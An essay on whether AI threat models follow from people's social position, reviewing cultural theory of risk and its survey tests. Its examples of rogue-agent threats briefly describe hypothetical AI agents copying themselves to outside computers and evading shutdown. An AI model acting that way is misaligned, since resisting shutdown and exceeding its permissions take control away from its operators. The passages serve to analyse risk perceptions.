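# Do AI Threat Models Reflect the Social Position of the People Who Hold Them?

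## The theory that groups choose their dangers, and the three kinds of AI threat

A threat model describes how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm, including who or what would cause it, by what steps, and to whom. The term comes from computer security, where it implies an attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks have no clear attacker. In debates about AI, people often use "threat model" for harms with or without an attacker.

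Well-informed people disagree about which threat model deserves the most attention. Suppose a researcher at an AI company most fears a system that escapes human control, an official from a security ministry most fears terrorists who use an AI model to build a weapon, and an economist most fears a handful of companies that gather so much wealth and power that voters can no longer check them. All three have read much the same papers. Could someone who knew only where they worked have guessed what each feared most?

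In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published *Risk and Culture*, which tried to explain why Americans had become so afraid of pollution and nuclear power. Their cultural theory of risk holds that people choose which of many possible dangers to worry about, and that the choice depends on the kind of group they belong to. A more ordinary explanation is that people know most about the dangers close to their own work, so a virologist thinks of viruses. On either account, a person's threat model should correlate with their social position, meaning their employer, occupation, discipline, funding, gender, class and country. The accounts give different reasons for the link, so they also differ on what an outsider should make of it.

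### Misuse, rogue agents and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division missed a great deal, and added a third perspective they called structural. Many later schemes resemble theirs. Of the lists Chin collects, one has misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and another has malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs.

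A misuse threat is harm from people who deliberately use AI for attacks, fraud, repression or weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include fake video for political disruption, automated phishing, and drones that find their own targets and work as flying bombs.

Their category of accidents covers any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Much of the argument about advanced AI concerns a narrower category, rogue-agent threats, which are harms from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. For example, a software agent assigned to keep a service running might copy itself to outside computers so that its operators cannot switch it off. Chin separates hazards of incompetence, where a model fails at something people want, as the car does, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds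 at something they do not want, as the agent does.

A structural threat is harm that comes from incentives, competition or concentrated power rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their main example from nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. They compare this to the European railroads of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. On one disputed reading, the railroads thereby helped cause a war that few had wanted. Structural threats also include monopoly, the loss of jobs to machines and the erosion of privacy.

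The three families can overlap in one event, because misuse concerns someone's intention, a rogue agent concerns the cause, and structure concerns the conditions in which people and machines act. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

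The car in this example could be replaced by an AI agent. A company learns that a rival will launch next month, cuts its own testing short, and releases an agent with a flaw that the missing tests would have caught. The agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it and evades attempts to shut it down. An engineer will call this a rogue-agent threat, since the agent did the damage. An economist will call it a structural threat, since some company was bound to do this sooner or later if the race went on. Both are right about the facts, but they stop at different points along the same chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that discussions of misuse and accidents usually stop at the last cause. They suggest asking what one might ask about an avalanche, which is why the slope was so steep, regardless of who set it off.

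*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on their article, concludes that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One reader replied that "accident" was the wrong word even for the Uber crash, because the engineers had put appearances ahead of safety. The discussion also produced a finer scale, taken from the law, that runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to true accident. This makes it harder to compare the fears of different professions. If a questionnaire makes people choose one kind of threat, some of the disagreements it records will only be about how far back to trace the causes.

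Where a person stops may depend on their training. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that people who worried about misuse wanted lessons from biotechnology and other fields whose results can serve peaceful or hostile ends, while people who worried about accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Structural questions, they argued, needed social scientists and historians. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science, and Dafoe had published on the causes of war and peace, so they were calling for more people with backgrounds like their own. They may well have been right. Few engineers would have thought of the railroads of 1914, and the training that inclines people toward a view can also let them see something real.

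### Danger as a way of casting blame

Cultural theory goes further than explanations based on training. It grew out of Mary Douglas's work on taboo in the 1960s. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, held that anyone who ate vegetables had to fast for twelve hours and take a purge before drinking milk, or the cows would suffer. A reviewer of *Risk and Culture* explained in The New York Review of Books in September 1982 that the rule kept the Hima apart from the farmers who competed with them for land, and left only the Hima able to keep cattle. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) repeats an example from fourteenth-century Europe, where foul water was a constant danger but became a political matter only when persecutors of the Jews accused them of poisoning the wells.

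Douglas (1992), in *Risk and Blame*, calls this a forensic theory of danger because, like a court, it looks for a culprit. When disaster strikes, "someone already unpopular is going to be blamed for it." Her example is a woman who has died. The mourners ask why, and their community accepts only a few answers, each of which requires a particular response. In one kind of community, she died because she broke a taboo or offended the ancestors, so the survivors perform purification rites and are warned to obey the laws. In another, a rival had stronger magic and she was too slow to protect her own interests, so her people seek compensation or revenge. In a third, an enemy of the community killed her, probably a traitor hidden inside it, and everyone joins the hunt. Where people hardly form a community, they may blame anything, from witches to faulty machinery, and no standard action follows.

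A shared danger gives members of a group a way to press their duties on one another, and the stronger the group's solidarity, the more readily its members treat a natural disaster as a sign of somebody's bad behavior. For years Douglas accepted that modern societies were an exception, since science had shown them the real causes of things, but the disputes over nuclear power and river pollution changed her mind.

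The theory does not require cynicism, since Douglas is explicit that members of a community do not consciously decide on a pattern of blame. Dangers enter their arguments about how to live together "spontaneously", a word that does not explain how this happens. One plausible mechanism, which goes beyond her text, is that over years of conversation people quarrel over explanations that blame the group's own way of doing things, but agree with and repeat those that blame its rivals. Members would also leave a voluntary group if they shared no fears. Over time, the surviving groups would be those whose dangers suit them, even though no member chose a danger for that reason.

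### Grid, group and four worldviews

Douglas classified groups along two dimensions to explain which dangers suit which groups. Group measures how strongly a person is tied to a group with clear boundaries. According to Prospect's *Mary Douglas remembered*, it rises with the number of things members do together, the trials they go through and the difficulty of getting in. Grid measures how far rules and ranks constrain a person. Tansey and O'Riordan relay a shorter definition, in which group limits whom people deal with and grid limits how. A soldier in a regiment scores high on both. Thompson (1980), in *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, contrasts a high-caste Hindu, whose rules about food and purity come from the caste's rank among other castes, with a member of an egalitarian commune, who belongs just as firmly but has no rank and few rules.

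Each combination of high and low gives a type of social environment, and each type goes with a worldview, which is a general preference about how society should be organized. Later writers added a view of nature. They borrowed it from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who had found that managers of forests and fisheries had different ideas of how an ecosystem responds to a shock. These ideas are usually illustrated with a ball on a surface. Thompson added a view of time.

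| Worldview | Grid | Group | Typical setting | Nature, as a ball on a surface | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Ministry, army, large bureaucracy | In a hollow with a rim: safe within limits that experts can find | Long and short term in balance; the organization can steer both |
| Egalitarian | Low | High | Commune, protest group | On top of an upturned bowl: any push may be the last | The long term dominates; change must come now |
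| Individualist | Low | Low | Market, network of entrepreneurs | At the bottom of a deep bowl: it always rolls back | The short term dominates; the future will be more of the same |
| Fatalist | High | Low | People under others' rules, with no group of their own | On a flat table: it may go anywhere | Only the short term; life is a lottery |

In *Risk and Culture*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the 1982 book, Adams (2016) applies the types to the British debate over compulsory seat belts. Hierarchists, who believe in imposed rules, proposed the law. Individualists replied that adults may take what risks they like with their own lives. Egalitarians paid little attention until somebody suggested that belted drivers would drive less carefully and kill more pedestrians and cyclists. They joined the debate once the danger had a victim and a culprit. Adams tells the story to illustrate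 the scheme, so it cannot be used to test it.

The scheme is less tidy than it looks. Thompson counted five types, including the hermit, who withdraws from both grid and group, and had no objection in principle to three, six or eight if they worked better. Tansey and O'Riordan stress that the types describe social environments and that one organization can contain several. They cite a hospital study in which the surgeons worked in a competitive, individualist culture while the radiation protection officer worked in one governed by rules. An AI company may likewise have an individualist product team and a hierarchical security department. Knowing that someone works for such a company would then reveal rather little about their grid and group.

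### The center and the border

*Risk and Culture* applied these ideas to the United States. Americans were living longer than ever, but from the late 1960s many of them felt more at risk, above all from pollution. Douglas and Wildavsky concluded that this feeling must have a social source. They divided American public life into a center and a border, and titled two of their chapters "The Center is Complacent" and "The Border is Alarmed". The center consists of markets and hierarchies, meaning big business and big government, and people there expect the future to resemble the past. The border consists of voluntary groups that define themselves against the center. According to Tansey and O'Riordan, the border grew because the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal had discredited the center and society had become richer and more mature.

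Douglas and Wildavsky called the typical border group a sect. Douglas later used the less loaded word enclave, meaning a tightly bounded group with few internal ranks, held together by its opposition to a larger outside world. Its main problem is that members can leave. It has no salaries or promotions to keep them, and no accepted authority to settle quarrels. A principle of equality helps, since nobody has a superior to resent. An outside threat helps more, and bigger threats create stronger bonds, while a local problem that a council could quickly fix would do little to hold the group together. Members come to share, in a phrase quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books, "an image of threatening evil on a cosmic scale", for which "the idea of global, irreversible damage serves well." A hidden danger serves especially well, because officials at the center cannot easily show that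 it is absent.

Douglas and Wildavsky used paired cases as evidence. The Amish and the Hutterites are both Anabaptist communities. The Amish are egalitarian, choose leaders by lot, reject modern tools and favor natural cures, while the Hutterites give every member a rank, buy the best equipment and send their sick to good clinics. In the environmental movement, older members of the Sierra Club feared that rapid growth would change the club's character, a worry Douglas and Wildavsky considered typical of hierarchies. The leader who had driven the growth lost a vote, left and founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and campaigned against pollution.

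The reviewer enjoyed the pairs but called the whole "a scanty and ill-tested theoretical map", which seems fair. In the Sierra Club case especially, the causation could run the other way, since people who already feared pollution may have left to build a group that suited them. The review's sharper complaint was that *Risk and Culture* does not emphasize that some pollution is real. Factory smoke harms lungs, while vegetables in a herder's stomach do not harm the cows. Douglas taught for years in London, not far from a liquefied gas plant on the Thames. In 1978 a British government report estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident there that would kill more than 1,500 people. The reviewer suggested that sociology is hardly needed to explain why people who live near such a plant fear it.

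The book also acknowledged a bias toward the center and recommended resilient central institutions. The reviewer pointed out that it could as easily have concluded that a world of fast-changing technology needs many more alarmed border groups to notice new dangers in time.

### What the theory predicts for AI

Wildavsky died in 1993 and Douglas in 2007, and neither sorted AI dangers by worldview, so the predictions below are derived from their theory. Because AI is not part of nature, the ball on the surface here represents society under pressure from a new technology. The question for each worldview is then how large a push society can take and who is likely to push it.

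Hierarchists live by ranks, procedures and authorized roles, and have these to defend. They think society can absorb a powerful technology as long as qualified people set the limits and others respect them. The danger that fits this view is someone getting hold of the technology without permission. The reviewer of *Risk and Culture* noted that a hierarchical state finds much of its risk in foreign politics and otherwise fears disruption from within, such as dissidents and crime. For AI, the corresponding threat is misuse by outsiders, meaning terrorists, criminals and hostile states, along with employees who leak models to them. The matching remedies are licenses, background checks and secure buildings, all of which give hierarchies more work.

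Egalitarians believe that large organizations corrupt. They see society as fragile and the most powerful people as the most likely to destabilize it. The theory therefore predicts that they will fear structural threats, above all monopoly, surveillance and the replacement of workers, and will blame the companies and governments that gain from these. They should also distrust any remedy that leaves those organizations in charge, however strict its rules, and prefer to halt a technology, break up its owners or give decisions to the people affected.

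Individualists think the ball rolls back by itself, so they expect most harms from AI to prompt somebody to invent a cure. The serious danger for them is interference with that inventing. The second kind of mourner in Douglas's example, who blames a death on a quicker rival, suggests that individualists should also fear that their company or country will lose the race. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, an essay from a free-market think tank that takes up Wildavsky's legacy, matches this outlook in tone. It laments that Americans "are afraid of economic growth and technological advance" although these explain most of their well-being. Overregulation and lost competition are hard to place in any of the three families, because the harm comes from having too little AI or having it too late. A survey that lists only harms from AI will therefore record individualists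 as unworried.

Fatalists follow rules that others make and have no group to speak for them. Likely examples are people whose schedule, pay or dismissal depends on software they cannot question. The theory predicts that they will be resigned, believing that AI will do whatever it does and that fear is a waste of effort. They will barely appear in the evidence. Thompson held that people who see only the short term produce no experts, so a survey of experts will not find any fatalists.

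In 2002 Adams and Thompson told Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to expect attacks from egalitarians for protecting the public too little and from individualists for restricting business too much. They predicted that fatalists would have no influence. More than ten years later, Adams found that the forecast still held. An agency that regulates AI should expect the same pattern.

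Rogue-agent threats are a problem for the theory because several worldviews lead to them. A machine that hides its aims, escapes once and can never be recalled threatens global, irreversible damage, so it fits an enclave's worldview. Some observers have applied this reading to the AI safety community. The same machine is also a failure of control, which fits the worldview of a hierarchist, who will ask for better tests, certified procedures and a competent authority. Individualists can fear rogue agents too. Thompson's motto for the entrepreneur is "If I don't do it somebody else will", and a founder with this fear can reason that the safest course is to build the first powerful system before a careless competitor does.

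The other families of threat are linked only a little more firmly to particular worldviews. Egalitarians can fear misuse if the misuser is a police force or an employer. Hierarchists can fear structural threats if the structure is the nuclear balance, which was Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example. Because these links are so weak, someone who already knows which threat a profession fears can always find a worldview to match, and such a match is no evidence for the theory.

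Perri 6, a British social scientist, had applied a related theory to AI much earlier. *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part I* (2001) drew on Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist whose work Douglas also used. According to the abstract of *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part II* (2001), which summarizes the argument of both articles, people project social fears onto AI, and these fears often arise where a system is autonomous enough to blur the line between a tool and an agent. 6 judged the story of an AI takeover to be a misplaced myth, but accepted that the accountability of AI systems raised real practical problems. The theory does not establish that a takeover is a myth, because explaining why people fear one does not show whether it could happen. Systems in 2001 could also do so little that their record does not settle what later ones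 could do.

Thompson remarks that notions of pollution and defilement flourish where people have boundaries to maintain, and hardly at all among entrepreneurs. Combined with the idea about blurred lines, this suggests that hierarchists and egalitarians should both be uneasy about machines that act like agents, and that individualists should not much care. This too is a derivation, but it can be tested, since it would be wrong if entrepreneurs turned out to be the people most afraid of rogue agents.

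A second way to sharpen the theory's predictions is to compare whom people blame for a threat and what they demand, as well as which threat they name. Enclave members who fear rogue agents should blame the AI companies and demand that the companies stop. Hierarchists should blame a missing safeguard and demand supervision by qualified people. Individualists should blame a reckless rival. If people in these settings all feared rogue agents but differed in these ways, cultural theory would have explained something that counting threats would not reveal.

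### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that position shapes what people fear can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Tansey and O'Riordan give engineers' formula for risk, R = P × M, where P is the probability of exposure to a harm and M is its magnitude. Position might affect P, so that a security official thinks an AI-assisted attack is more likely than a professor does. It might affect M, so that the two agree on the odds but differ on how bad the attack would be. Differences in P and M can also cancel out. A person who sees a 1 percent chance of a million deaths and a person who sees a 10 percent chance of a hundred thousand disagree about both probability and magnitude, but their expected loss is the same, ten thousand deaths.

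Position might also affect which dangers people notice, before they apply the formula. A person who has never thought of a danger assigns it no P and no M. The subtitle of *Risk and Culture* is "An Essay on the Selection of Technological and Environmental Dangers", and selection depends mainly on what people notice. The book begins with a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry and action. They could have done this without misjudging how common leprosy was. Thompson saw that this raises a difficulty for talk of acceptable risk, because it is odd to say that people accept a risk they have never heard of.

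The last claim is about remedies. Two people can agree that a danger exists, how likely it is and how bad, and still disagree over whether to ban, license, insure or ignore it. Chin lists different remedies for different threats: checks on customers and stronger security for the model if the harm is intentional, and better accountability and analysis of failures if it is unintentional. The preference for a remedy may come first, since someone who wants it for other reasons, such as to bring in work or weaken a rival, has a motive to favor the threat that would justify it. This is close to Douglas's own mechanism, in which people start from a form of organization that they want to defend.

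The more mundane explanation is that people know their own field best. This accounts well for which dangers people notice, moderately well for how likely they think those dangers are, and less well for which remedies they favor. If virologists merely knew more about viruses, they would worry more about engineered ones, but they couldn't learn from virology whether a ministry or a market should deal with the problem. So if social position predicted which remedies people favor, even among those who agree on the facts, that would favor cultural theory, or plain self-interest, over expertise.

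Social position also needs to be kept separate from worldview. In Douglas's theory, life in a certain kind of group produces a worldview, which helps to sustain the group. Dan Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* gives the example of an egalitarian way of life, which generates an egalitarian worldview and draws support from it. But theorists disagree about how closely position and worldview are linked. Douglas thought that people look for consistency, so somebody from a hierarchical family will choose a hierarchical job. The anthropologist Steve Rayner thought that they "flit like butterflies from context to context", as Tansey and O'Riordan quote him, and change their arguments as they go. If Douglas is right, an AI researcher who leaves a company for a government institute would keep the old threat model. If Rayner is right, the researcher would soon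 argue like the new colleagues.

Most of the numerical evidence concerns worldview alone, since a questionnaire can measure whether people favor equality far more easily than it can measure the grid and group of their working lives. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, for instance, reports that individualism and egalitarianism help drive attitudes toward AI, and it treats both as personal values. Someone can hold egalitarian views while working in a ministry, or want rules while working for a start-up. A survey showing that egalitarians fear concentrated power therefore links one attitude to another, and people's employer, discipline and salary may have influenced neither.

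## Tests of the theory on nuclear, environmental and other technological risks

Karl Dake, whose doctorate Wildavsky supervised at Berkeley, began the practice of measuring worldviews by questionnaire. *Orienting Dispositions in the Perception of Risk* (Dake 1991) drew on day-long assessments of 300 people from the San Francisco Bay area. Dake searched the assessment questions for statements that a hierarchist, an individualist or an egalitarian ought to agree with, because the questions had not been designed to test cultural theory. A hierarchist should agree that the young lack discipline, an individualist that the most able rise to the top, and an egalitarian that the world needs a "fairness revolution". Dake gave each person a separate score for each worldview, and later added a scale for fatalism.

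The same people had also rated how serious a problem each of 36 concerns was for society, from inflation and crime to nuclear energy. The correlations broadly followed the theory. Egalitarians worried more about technology and the environment, hierarchists about social deviance, and individualists about economic trouble. Hierarchists and individualists both worried less than others about technology and the environment. Two weaknesses were visible from the start. The hierarchy and individualism scales correlated strongly with each other, which made the two types hard to tell apart, and Dake published only the statistically significant correlations.

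### How much a correlation explains

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square, R², is the share of the variance, or spread, in people's answers that a statistical model accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 gives an R² of 0.09, or 9 percent. Suppose people rate the risk of nuclear power from 0 to 100, and the ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Guessing 50 for everyone gives an average squared error of 400. If egalitarianism correlates with the ratings at 0.3, adjusting each guess for the person's egalitarianism score cuts this error by 9 percent, to 364. The typical error then falls from 20 points to about 19.

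If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 percent of the more egalitarian half of a population will also be in the half that worries more about nuclear power, compared with 40 percent of the less egalitarian half. That difference could change the result of a referendum, even though the correlation is too weak to predict any one person's fears well.

Statistical significance depends heavily on sample size. Among a thousand people, a correlation of about 0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it explains only about 1 percent of the variance.

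### The European results

For *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (1996), Marris, Langford and O'Riordan interviewed 131 residents of Norwich, England, about 13 risks, including sunbathing, nuclear power, mugging and war. The interviews lasted nearly an hour, and only 30 percent of the households approached took part. For each risk, participants judged how risky it was, how many people it killed, how many it injured, how much it harmed things other than people, and how acceptable it was.

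The strongest correlation between a worldview and any of these judgments was 0.34, which explains about 11 percent of the variance, and most were far weaker. Still, 77 of the 260 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would have produced about 13. The team also recorded 25 predictions beforehand and counted 18 as correct. That is a better record than the size of the correlations suggests, but the scoring was generous because a prediction counted as correct if it held for any one of the five kinds of judgment.

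Cultural theory predicted that hierarchists would worry about the ozone layer, since scientists and governments had declared it a serious problem, but they worried less than other people. Cultural theorists also expected individualists to dread war, because it ruins trade and makes contracts worthless, yet individualists were less concerned about it. Marris and colleagues suggested that respondents had the Balkans in mind, where the fighting hardly affected British business. This explanation is sensible, but it came after the result, and a theory is hard to refute when its failed predictions can be explained so easily.

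*Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998) analyzed a much larger sample of 1,022 people, chosen to match the French population by age, sex, occupation and region. In interviews in May 1993, respondents rated 20 risks and answered 20 of Dake's items in translation. The strongest correlation, between hierarchy and fear of terrorism, was only 0.20. Egalitarianism correlated with fear of nuclear power stations at 0.12, or 1.4 percent of the variance. All four worldviews together explained 6.3 percent of the variance in ratings of terrorism, 2.8 percent for nuclear power, and about 3 percent on average across the 20 risks.

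The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had reviewed mainly European studies in which the worldview scales explained about 5 percent of the variance. To test whether translation had weakened the scales, Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's original American items to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California. They also rated Dake's 36 concerns, with one update for the end of the Soviet Union, and 51 technological and environmental risks on a scale from 0 to 100. The worldviews correlated with the concerns in much the same pattern as in Dake's data, which came from a rather different group about 15 years earlier. But they explained on average 9.3 percent of the variance in concerns and only 3.4 percent in risk ratings.

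| Study | Respondents | What they judged | Variance explained by worldviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marris and colleagues | 131 residents of Norwich | Riskiness of 13 hazards | At most 12% |
| Brenot and colleagues | 1,022 people across France | Personal danger from 20 hazards | At most 6.3%, about 3% on average |
| Sjöberg | 141 church members in California | 51 risks | 3.4% on average |
| Sjöberg | The same church members | 36 societal concerns | 9.3% on average |

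### Is five percent a failure?

Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory is wrong, arguing that a good theory must explain a sizable part of what it sets out to explain. Marris and colleagues had found similar numbers in Norwich but thought they supported the theory. They disagreed partly about which figure to emphasize. Marris and colleagues stressed the highest share of variance explained for any single risk, while Sjöberg preferred the average, which is the fairer summary if the theory is meant to cover risks in general.

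Some researchers also described their results optimistically. Peters and Slovic (1996), in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, described worldviews and emotionally charged images as highly predictive of how people saw nuclear power. Sjöberg found that their egalitarian scale correlated with four concerns about technology at −0.22, −0.10, −0.01 and 0.02, all weak by ordinary standards.

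Critics of the theory had a rival explanation that predicted risk judgments much better. Psychologists of risk had long asked people whether a hazard fills them with dread, threatens future generations or kills many people at once. In Norwich, nine such characteristics explained up to 50 percent of the variance in people's judgments of a risk. Marris and colleagues replied that comparing these characteristics with worldviews is unfair, because saying that a hazard fills you with dread is almost the same as saying that it is risky. None of their worldview items mentioned risk, health, technology or the environment, which made it harder for worldviews to predict risk judgments.

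The same reply applies to Sjöberg's most successful model, which explained 48 percent of the variance in risk ratings. The model relied mainly on how high each person rated all the other risks and concerns. This shows that some people give high ratings to everything, but it can't explain why one person fears reactors and another fears burglars, which is what Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to know. A better test of their theory would first adjust for each person's average rating and then look at which dangers stand out. Sjöberg came close to this by adding Dake's scales to the same model. They raised the explained variance by less than 1 percentage point for risk ratings and by about 4 points for concerns, a poor result given that more than half of the variance was still unexplained.

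Poor measurement explains little of this. The items in each scale were only moderately consistent with one another. On Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency for which researchers usually want at least 0.7, the French scales scored between 0.44 and 0.60 and the Californian ones between 0.60 and 0.73. Measurement error of this kind makes a real relationship look weaker than it is, but Sjöberg calculated that correcting for it would raise the share of variance explained only from 5 to 7 percent.

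The choice of respondents may matter more. R² depends on how much the people in a sample differ from one another, and a survey of one town or one church will include few people at the extremes. Sjöberg cites earlier work by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter on American elites, ranging from the military to liberal media leaders. Two scales of political ideology explained more than 40 percent of the variance in how risky those elites thought nuclear plants were. In the Fresno church, a set of political scales that included Rothman and Lichter's explained 4.9 percent of the variance in concern about nuclear energy. Sjöberg suspected that the elites varied more and that the risk questions they were asked were closer to politics. People who argue about AI for a living may resemble those elites more than a congregation in Fresno, so political scales could explain more of the variance among them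 than they did in the European studies.

Worldviews are also more closely related to some kinds of judgment than others. In Norwich, egalitarians found 10 of the 13 risks less acceptable than other people did, but worldviews had much less to do with estimates of deaths and injuries. For example, egalitarians did not associate car driving with more casualties, but they did think it more harmful to things other than people, and less acceptable. The strongest correlations in the study, up to 0.46, involved opinions about nature, industry and who should make decisions. Brenot and colleagues noticed the same pattern across countries, and concluded that the scales predict which policies people prefer much better than they predict ratings of risk.

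Worldviews seem to have little effect on people's estimates of a danger's probability and magnitude, but more effect on their views about blame and remedies. This fits Douglas's idea that people use dangers to argue about how to live together. A survey that asks AI researchers only for the probability of a catastrophe may therefore leave out the views that cultural theory is best able to explain.

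### Does the scale contain its own answer?

Overlap between the measures may also help explain Dake's higher correlations. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* prints the eight statements in Dake's egalitarian scale. Three of them describe US interference in foreign affairs, the misuse of scientific and expert knowledge, and racial injustice as very serious problems in society today. The same three problems are on the list of 36 concerns that the scale was supposed to predict. In the Californian replication, egalitarianism correlated with concern about racial injustice at 0.59, partly because both measures included that concern.

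A worldview scale can correlate with a fear simply because one of its items asks about that fear. Suppose a scale adds up eight uncorrelated items with equal variance. The sum will correlate with each item at 1/√8, or about 0.35. If one item repeats the question the scale is meant to predict, and people answer it the same way both times, the researcher will find a correlation of about 0.35 even if worldviews do not exist. Most of the correlations between worldviews and fears in Norwich, France and Fresno were smaller than that.

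Another egalitarian item is the claim that big institutions and technological growth hinder sharing and brotherhood. Anyone who agrees with it has already expressed suspicion of technology, so it is unsurprising that egalitarians in Fresno were more concerned about the dangers of technology (a correlation of 0.36). Similarly, the individualism scale includes support for less regulation of business, and one of the concerns is federal over-regulation.

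The British and French scales largely avoided this problem. Their items covered topics such as taxes on the rich, discipline and trust in other people, and their correlations with risk were low but not zero. Overlap may therefore explain part of the gap between Dake's results and the later ones, but not the whole relationship.

### Kahan's two scales

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, found a more basic fault. Dake's method scores each person separately on each worldview, so someone can count as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and then the theory makes no clear prediction about what that person will fear. This is common. In Norwich, only 18 of 129 people scored above the midpoint on just one worldview, and most of the rest did so on several.

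Kahan and colleagues replaced the separate scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and represents grid, and the other runs from individualism to communitarianism and represents group. Each person gets one position on each scale, which together place them at a single point on a map. People near the hierarchical end agree that society has become too soft and feminine, or that the women's rights movement has gone too far. People near the individualist end agree that government interferes too much in everyday life. In samples of the US public, both scales are more internally consistent than Dake's, each with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7.

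None of these statements mentions a technology, but one is that government regulations are "almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". Somebody who believes this has a reason to doubt any danger whose obvious remedy is regulation, so the predictor and the outcome still overlap somewhat. This is less of a problem than the overlap in Dake's work because, according to the theory, people judge a danger partly by the remedy it would call for.

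Kahan's new map leaves out the fatalists, whom Douglas described as living under many rules but belonging to no group. In their place he puts the hierarchical individualist, modelled on the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but rules it as a hierarchy in which wives, children and ranch hands all have their places. Kahan says he has never understood why fatalism would be a way of life rather than a personality trait. Douglas complained that the scales had an American feel, and Kahan largely accepts this, because a Swede or a Brazilian has no reason to hear the same meaning in a remark about welfare cheats.

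One American survey tested both approaches on the same people. Respondents rated their personal risk from ten hazards, including pesticides, guns, Ebola and airplane crashes. They also answered Kahan's items and an improved version of Dake's, and responded to a few short paragraphs that each described one worldview. After the researchers controlled for demographic differences, the improved Dake items explained somewhat more of the variance than Kahan's. The paragraphs better distinguished hierarchists from individualists. No measure was consistently best at predicting who would worry more. By the usual convention, Kahan's scales had at least a small effect for only five of the ten hazards, and a medium effect only for climate change, one of the most politically divided subjects in America.

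That result suggests that worldviews may just be political views. Group and grid are supposed to be independent, but Kahan's two scales usually correlate at 0.3 to 0.4 in American samples, and in one sample they correlated at 0.74, which makes them close to a single left-right scale. Sjöberg had already found this overlap with politics in Dake's scales. Across the 36 concerns, the correlations for individualism were nearly the same size as those for a standard measure of political liberalism, but opposite in sign. The psychologist Sander van der Linden later objected that cultural cognition is not really a theory of culture or of cognition, but a thesis about why people with opposing politics disagree over a few scientific issues. His objection seems right about much of the American evidence. It matters less if the question is only whether fear of a technology follows from something other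 than facts about the technology, since politics would count as well as culture.

Two dimensions may be too few to describe worldviews outside the United States. *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, by Xue, Hine and colleagues, combined Dake's and Kahan's items in a survey of 515 Beijing residents and found that four dimensions described the answers best. A 2014 meta-analysis, also led by Xue, pooled studies of worldviews and environmental risk and found generally modest effects. Xue's team had expected fatalists to be indifferent, but found that they feared natural hazards. In the French data, too, fatalism correlated most strongly with fear of natural catastrophes, at 0.16.

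Many factors besides worldviews help explain attitudes to risk. *Science Literacy or Value Predisposition*, a meta-analysis of public opinion on nuclear energy, found that acceptance depended on sex, education, knowledge, trust and perceived benefits, risks and costs, and that it varied by country and period. In Fresno, trust in the officials who handled a problem explained 23 percent of the variance in concerns, more than twice as much as Dake's scales.

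### One set of facts, two reactions

All the evidence so far is correlational, so it doesn't show what causes what. Kahan's version of the theory, cultural cognition, proposes a mechanism: people process evidence in ways that protect their identity as members of a group. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested this idea on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because few members of the public knew much about it. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, they noted that people still readily had opinions on its risks.

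Polls had found that the few Americans who claimed to know about nanotechnology mostly thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators inferred that everyone else would agree as they learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in an experiment with about 1,850 people. Some received balanced information about possible risks and benefits, and others received none.

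Compared with people who had read nothing, hierarchical and individualistic people who read the information were more likely to think that nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, while egalitarian and communitarian readers were more likely to think the opposite. The researchers also offered an explanation for the polls. People who said they were familiar with nanotechnology already tended to be individualists and hierarchists, so the apparent effect of knowledge probably reflected who had chosen to learn about the subject.

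This experiment is the best evidence in the field that worldviews affect how people judge risks, because the researchers controlled who saw the information. They could not control who held which worldview, so some other difference between the groups, such as trust in industry, might have caused the split. The split also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. One reader may have learned from experience that companies hide their mistakes, and another that new products usually turn out well. Both could then read the same balanced page and reasonably give more weight to different halves of it.

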